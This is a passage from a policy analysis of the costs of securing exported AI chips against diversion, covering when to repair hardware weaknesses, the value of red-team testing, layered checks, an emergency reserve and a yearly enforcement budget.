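Each attack in Böhme and Moore's example destroys only 2.5% of the asset's value, and the defender sees it at once. Neither may be true of AI chips. Suppose a chip design has *m* possible weaknesses, each costing *f* to repair, and attackers will use only one of them. Repairing all of them in advance costs *mf*. Waiting costs one repair plus the damage, *L* per year, for the *t* years between the first diversion and the repair. Waiting is cheaper when

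*L* × *t* < (*m* − 1) × *f*

If there are five possible weaknesses and each costs $60 million to repair (invented figures), waiting and repairing only the one that is attacked saves $240 million compared with repairing all five in advance. If the government notices the attack and completes the repair within a year, waiting is better as long as the damage is at most $240 million a year. If that takes six years, the limit is only $40 million a year. The chance that nobody attacks at all would raise both limits.

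The delay could easily be long, because if smugglers copy a chip's key, the chip will still appear to report from its licensed address after they divert it. *Are We Compromised?* (Pham and Cid, 2012) studies a defender in this position. It extends a game called FlipIt, in which an attacker and a defender can each secretly seize control of the same resource, by letting the players pay to check the resource's current state. For chips, the equivalent checks are site visits and laboratory tests of returned hardware. A government that plans to wait for attacks therefore has to spend money looking for them.

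Repairs to hardware are also slow. A new mechanism would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread at the pace Ansari cites for on-chip metering. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that research on such mechanisms "cannot be purely reactive". They want researchers to prepare a set of tools now, so that governments can later choose whether to use them. This costs much less than installing every tool. Firmware can be updated faster. The sealed device that Petrie and colleagues propose would have an adjustable update deadline, so after an incident a government could shorten it from three months to a few weeks.

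*The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the iterated weakest link model to spending before a product's release. Careful engineering at that stage reduces the defender's uncertainty about the product's weaknesses and raises the attacker's costs. It makes sense to wait and respond to problems that a firmware update can fix, and to spend in advance on problems that only a new chip can fix.

Böhme and Moore count only the defender's own losses, and they warn that the public may need more protection than is best for the defender. A chip maker that bears 5% of the damage will find waiting attractive long after waiting has become a bad choice for the country.

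### When nobody knows the odds

Suppose a weakness would cause $400 million of damage if it exists, and a repair would remove it. The repair's value depends on the decision rule.

| Rule | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|
| Minimize expected loss, with a 25% chance that the weakness exists | $100 million |
| Minimize expected loss, with the chance doubled as a safety margin | $200 million |
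| Minimize the largest possible regret | $200 million |
| Minimize the worst possible cost | $400 million |

Regret is the difference between what a decision cost and what the best decision would have cost in hindsight. Someone who pays $150 million for an unnecessary repair has a regret of $150 million. Someone who skips a necessary one has a regret of $250 million, the $400 million in damage minus the price of the repair. Someone who wants to minimize the largest possible regret would make the repair at any price below $200 million, half the damage.

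The minimax-regret rule doesn't use a probability, so it is attractive when experts disagree completely about the odds. But for an all-or-nothing repair, it gives the same answer as assuming a 50% chance of loss. If years of testing had brought that chance down to 1%, following the rule would still mean paying up to $200 million to avoid an expected loss of $4 million. The rule is reasonable for a new design with no test results, provided the experts at least agree on the damage, but it is wasteful once there is evidence about the odds, because it ignores that evidence.

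Minimizing expected loss is the best rule for recurring risks that the government can absorb, such as the diversion of a few hundred chips, because errors in either direction tend to average out. It works less well for one very large loss, where the result depends on a probability that nobody can check. Preparing only for the worst outcome is not a good alternative, because someone can always imagine a worse one.

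A safety margin is most useful where falling slightly short wastes the whole investment. In the earlier deterrence example, $125 of protective parts per chip made an attack unprofitable when smugglers gained a black-market premium of $15,000 per chip. If the premium doubled to $30,000, they would attack anyway. Preventing that takes $275 of parts per chip, which adds $150 million across the fleet. Since the attack would cause an expected loss of $600 million, the margin is worth buying if the chance of such a price rise is above 25%. A margin on the number of landmark servers is less valuable, because the operator can add more within months.

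### What a test is worth

Testing can replace some of this guesswork. Suppose there is a 25% chance of the $400 million weakness, and a repair costs $60 million. Without a test, the defender should pay for the repair, because the expected loss from skipping it is $100 million. With a perfect test, the defender would pay for the repair only if the weakness exists, which would cost $15 million on average. That is $45 million less than always paying for the repair, so the test is worth $45 million.

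Real tests miss things. Suppose a round of red-team work finds the weakness 60% of the time when it exists, and never reports one that isn't there. There are two possible results:

- The testers find the weakness, which has a 15% chance. The defender repairs it for $60 million.
- They find nothing, which has an 85% chance. The weakness still exists with a probability of about 12%, for an expected loss of $47 million. The repair costs more than that, so the defender skips it.

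The average cost is 0.15 × $60 million + 0.85 × $47 million, or $49 million. The test is therefore worth $11 million, a quarter of the value of a perfect one. If *d* is the chance of finding an existing weakness, the value in millions of dollars is

85*d* − 40

When *d* is below 47%, this is negative and the test is worth nothing, because the risk remaining after a clean result would still justify the repair. The defender would pay for the repair whatever the test found.

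Schneier's *Is Penetration Testing Worth it?* gives a simple version of the same principle, that a test is worth buying if the owner will fix what it finds. This is a strong reason to test before production. If repairing a finished chip cost $500 million and the flaw would do less damage than that, the owner would not repair it. The test result could still help decide where to send inspectors.

A second round can be worth more than the first. The table assumes that every earlier round found nothing and that each round has an independent 60% chance of finding the weakness.

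| Round | Chance that the weakness exists before the round | Value of the round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | $11 million |
| 2 | 12% | $24 million |
| 3 | 5% | $10 million |
| 4 | 2% | $4 million |

Before the first round, the defender already plans to pay for the repair, so finding the weakness changes nothing. The first round is valuable only because a clean result lets the defender skip the repair. After a clean first round, the defender plans to skip it, so finding the weakness in the second round saves $340 million. If each round costs $10 million, the defender should plan for two, and a third would only just cover its cost.

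A later extension of Böhme and Moore's model treats penetration testing, a form of red-team work, as a way to buy information. It proves that a defender who has started testing should continue until the system reaches a secure state, and it suggests that testing almost always raises the return on security spending. The second round in the table is valuable, which is consistent with continuing past the first. But no number of clean results would prove that a real chip is secure, so testing has to end when another round costs more than it is worth. That point comes much sooner if all the rounds use the same methods.

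### Layers that fail separately

Adding a different kind of check may protect more than improving an existing one. If each of three checks misses 20% of diverted chips and their failures are independent, only 0.8% of diverted chips get past all three. If there is also a 5% chance that one shared flaw, such as a stolen signing key, disables all the checks, the chance of missing a diverted chip rises to 5.8%. Adding a fourth check that depends on the same key would lower that only to 5.2%, while halving the chance of the shared flaw would lower it to 3.3%.

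The fingerprints that Tee and Happel measured are useful because they identify a chip without its key. Power meters and physical inspections don't depend on the key either. Location pings and attestation reports both depend on it, so together they provide less protection than two independent layers would.

Redundancy inside a chip can also provide less security than it appears to. Ansari compares two designs for limiting what a chip computes. One places a single monitoring processor in a sealed enclosure, which is easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure. The other spreads up to 10,000 small blocks across the chip, which together would take up less than 1% of an H100. Each block can stop part of the chip from working without a valid license. An attacker would have to disable many blocks, but they all follow the same design, so a mistake in that design could let the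 attacker defeat every one.

Not every layer has to run constantly. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using location pings as the first line of detection and sending inspectors, or requesting a video inspection, when something looks wrong. This saves money on visits, but some random visits are still needed because smugglers who have copied the keys will never trigger an alarm.

### A reserve for the break nobody expected

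If someone finds a cheap attack on the circuits themselves, the government will need money quickly. Replacing the whole hypothetical fleet would cost $30 billion, but the government could recall only the chips most likely to disappear. A recalled chip keeps much of its value because a data center in the United States could still use it. Suppose shipping, lost working time and the lower resale price come to $6,000 per chip. Recalling 100,000 chips would then cost $600 million, and emergency visits to all 500 sites at $20,000 each would add $10 million.

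With a 5% chance of such a break each year, the average cost is $30.5 million a year. Saving that amount each year would not be enough, because the reserve would hold only $122 million after four years, and the bill would be $610 million. The government could promise to cover the difference, require insurance, or collect a refundable deposit of $610 per chip from buyers. The deposit would be only about 2% of the chip's price and would make the full amount available from the first day.

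### A yearly budget for the fleet

The budget below aims for a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 10,000 chips from five emptied sites within a year. Inspectors recognize 80% of the diversions they come across, so they need about 280 random visits to reach that target. The red-team budget pays for two rounds of ten campaigns each, and the hardware budget includes the safety margin against a doubled premium.

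| Item | Calculation | Cost per year | Basis for the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote checks | $5 million for landmarks, $0.25 million for firmware, 10,940 alarms at $500 | $10.7 million | Published estimates for landmarks and firmware; alarm price invented |
| Site visits | 280 at $20,000 | $5.6 million | Assumed, between estimates of $3,000 and $80,000 |
| Red-team work | 20 campaigns at $1 million | $20.0 million | Invented |
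| Hardware security | $275 of parts per chip, spread over four years | $68.8 million | Invented |
| Reserve | 5% chance of a $610 million response | $30.5 million | Invented |
| Total | | $135.6 million | |

The total is about $136 per chip per year, or 0.45% of the fleet's purchase price. Only the prices for landmarks and firmware, which make up 4% of the total, come directly from published estimates. The visits could be much cheaper than Aarne and Grunewald's estimate, which works out to about $3,000 per visit. They call it an upper bound because competing auditors would look for cheaper methods. But visits are only 4% of the total, so even free visits would change it very little.

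The protective parts account for half the budget, and the maker has to pay for nearly all of them before the chips ship. These parts cost 46% of the expected loss they are meant to prevent, which is above Gordon and Loeb's 37% ceiling. That ceiling doesn't apply when spending has no effect until it reaches a threshold.

The next table shows how the budget changes when one input changes at a time. The chance of a break includes the 20% chance that a smuggling ring can develop an ordinary attack and the 5% yearly chance of a cheap attack that the parts don't stop. The calculation assumes a 50% chance that the black-market premium will double.

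| Input | Base value | Lower budget | Higher budget | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a break | 20% and 5% a year | A fifth as likely: $42 million | Twice as likely: $166 million | $124 million |
| Damage from a successful attack | $3 billion | $1 billion: $67 million | $10 billion: $136 million | $69 million |
| Smallest diversion that matters | 10,000 chips | 50,000 chips: $131 million | 16 chips: $173 million | $41 million |
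| Share of diversions inspectors recognize | 80% | 100%: $134 million | 40%: $142 million | $8 million |

The chance of a break has the largest effect because it determines both the size of the reserve and whether the protective parts are worth buying. If a break is a fifth as likely, the expected loss from the smuggling ring falls to $120 million, which is too little to justify spending $275 million on prevention. The parts also stop being worthwhile if the damage is only $1 billion. If the damage is $10 billion, the budget stays the same, because the parts that deter smugglers cost the same however much damage an attack would do. A loss that large could still justify extra layers against states, which the parts may not deter.

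The size of the smallest diversion that inspectors must detect has a modest effect on the number of chips they need to check, until the limit becomes very strict. A treaty that researchers proposed in 2025 sets the limit at 16 chips. Looking for 16 missing chips requires checking about 214,000 chips a year if inspectors recognize 80% of the missing chips they check for. At 100 chips per visit, that is about 2,140 visits.

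Inspection quality has the smallest effect on the budget only because extra visits are cheap. If inspectors had only a 40% chance of recognizing an emptied site on each visit, and the government still made 280 visits, the chance of finding at least one of the five emptied sites would drop from 95% to 72%. Enough extra visits to restore the 95% chance would cost less than $7 million a year, provided that each repeat visit to a site had an independent chance of success. This low cost is a reason to fix poor inspections promptly.

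The ranking also depends on how much each input varies. The chance of a break varies tenfold in the table, a modest range given that most of the safeguards have never faced a serious attack. Changes in different inputs can also combine. If the limit is 16 chips and each visit costs $80,000, visits alone cost $171 million and the whole budget is slightly more than $300 million.

### Is 1% of the fleet's value enough?

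One percent of the fleet's value is $300 million, more than twice the basic budget. If the protective parts kept chips idle 1% of the time, owners would lose $75 million a year, bringing the full cost to about $211 million, which is still below $300 million. For an export-control program like this one, 1% a year is therefore a generous upper limit.

Spending the full 1% every year would cost $1.2 billion over the chips' four years of service, twice the $600 million expected loss from the smuggling attack. Another $164 million a year is worth spending only if it prevents at least that much additional loss. The extra spending could easily do so under a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe, but probably could not in a program against ordinary smuggling.

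The total is a little more than the $122 million that BIS now spends on enforcement for all the goods it controls. Chip makers could pay for the parts, firmware and landmarks, and buyers could fund the reserve through deposits. The government would then pay about $31 million for the visits, alarm investigations and red-team work. The $450 million requested for BIS for 2027 could cover that, although Avellar and Grunewald warn that even this budget would not fully close the gap between the bureau's duties and its resources.

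### What should reopen the budget

The government should decide in advance which events will change its spending, because an agency that has just had an embarrassing failure will be tempted to buy whatever would have prevented that particular failure. If a red-team attack succeeds, the government should fund a repair. If two rounds of testing find nothing, it should stop looking for that kind of weakness and spend the next round's money on a different method. If it discovers an emptied site, it should immediately visit other sites with the same owner, supplier or auditor.

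A jump in the black-market price should also trigger a review. If inspectors make 280 visits a year and recognize an emptied site 80% of the time, an owner who empties a site has a 45% chance of being caught each year. If the government punishes only half of the owners it catches, the chance of punishment is 22%. Under the current maximum fine, that is enough to deter an owner who expects a 50% premium, but deterring one who expects a 100% premium requires a 33% chance. The government can't add parts to chips it has already exported, but it can reach 33% by raising the number of visits to about 417 a year, which would cost an extra $2.7 million a year.

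Nvidia's location checks have expanded in stages like these, although mainly in response to scandals. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the company first required Fleet Intelligence, its tracking software, for Southeast Asian cloud companies seeking official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. Because the checks run in software, Nvidia could extend the requirement to neoclouds elsewhere within weeks. The budget for protective parts, however, needs review before the maker finalizes each new chip design, using what testers and inspectors have learned from chips already in service.
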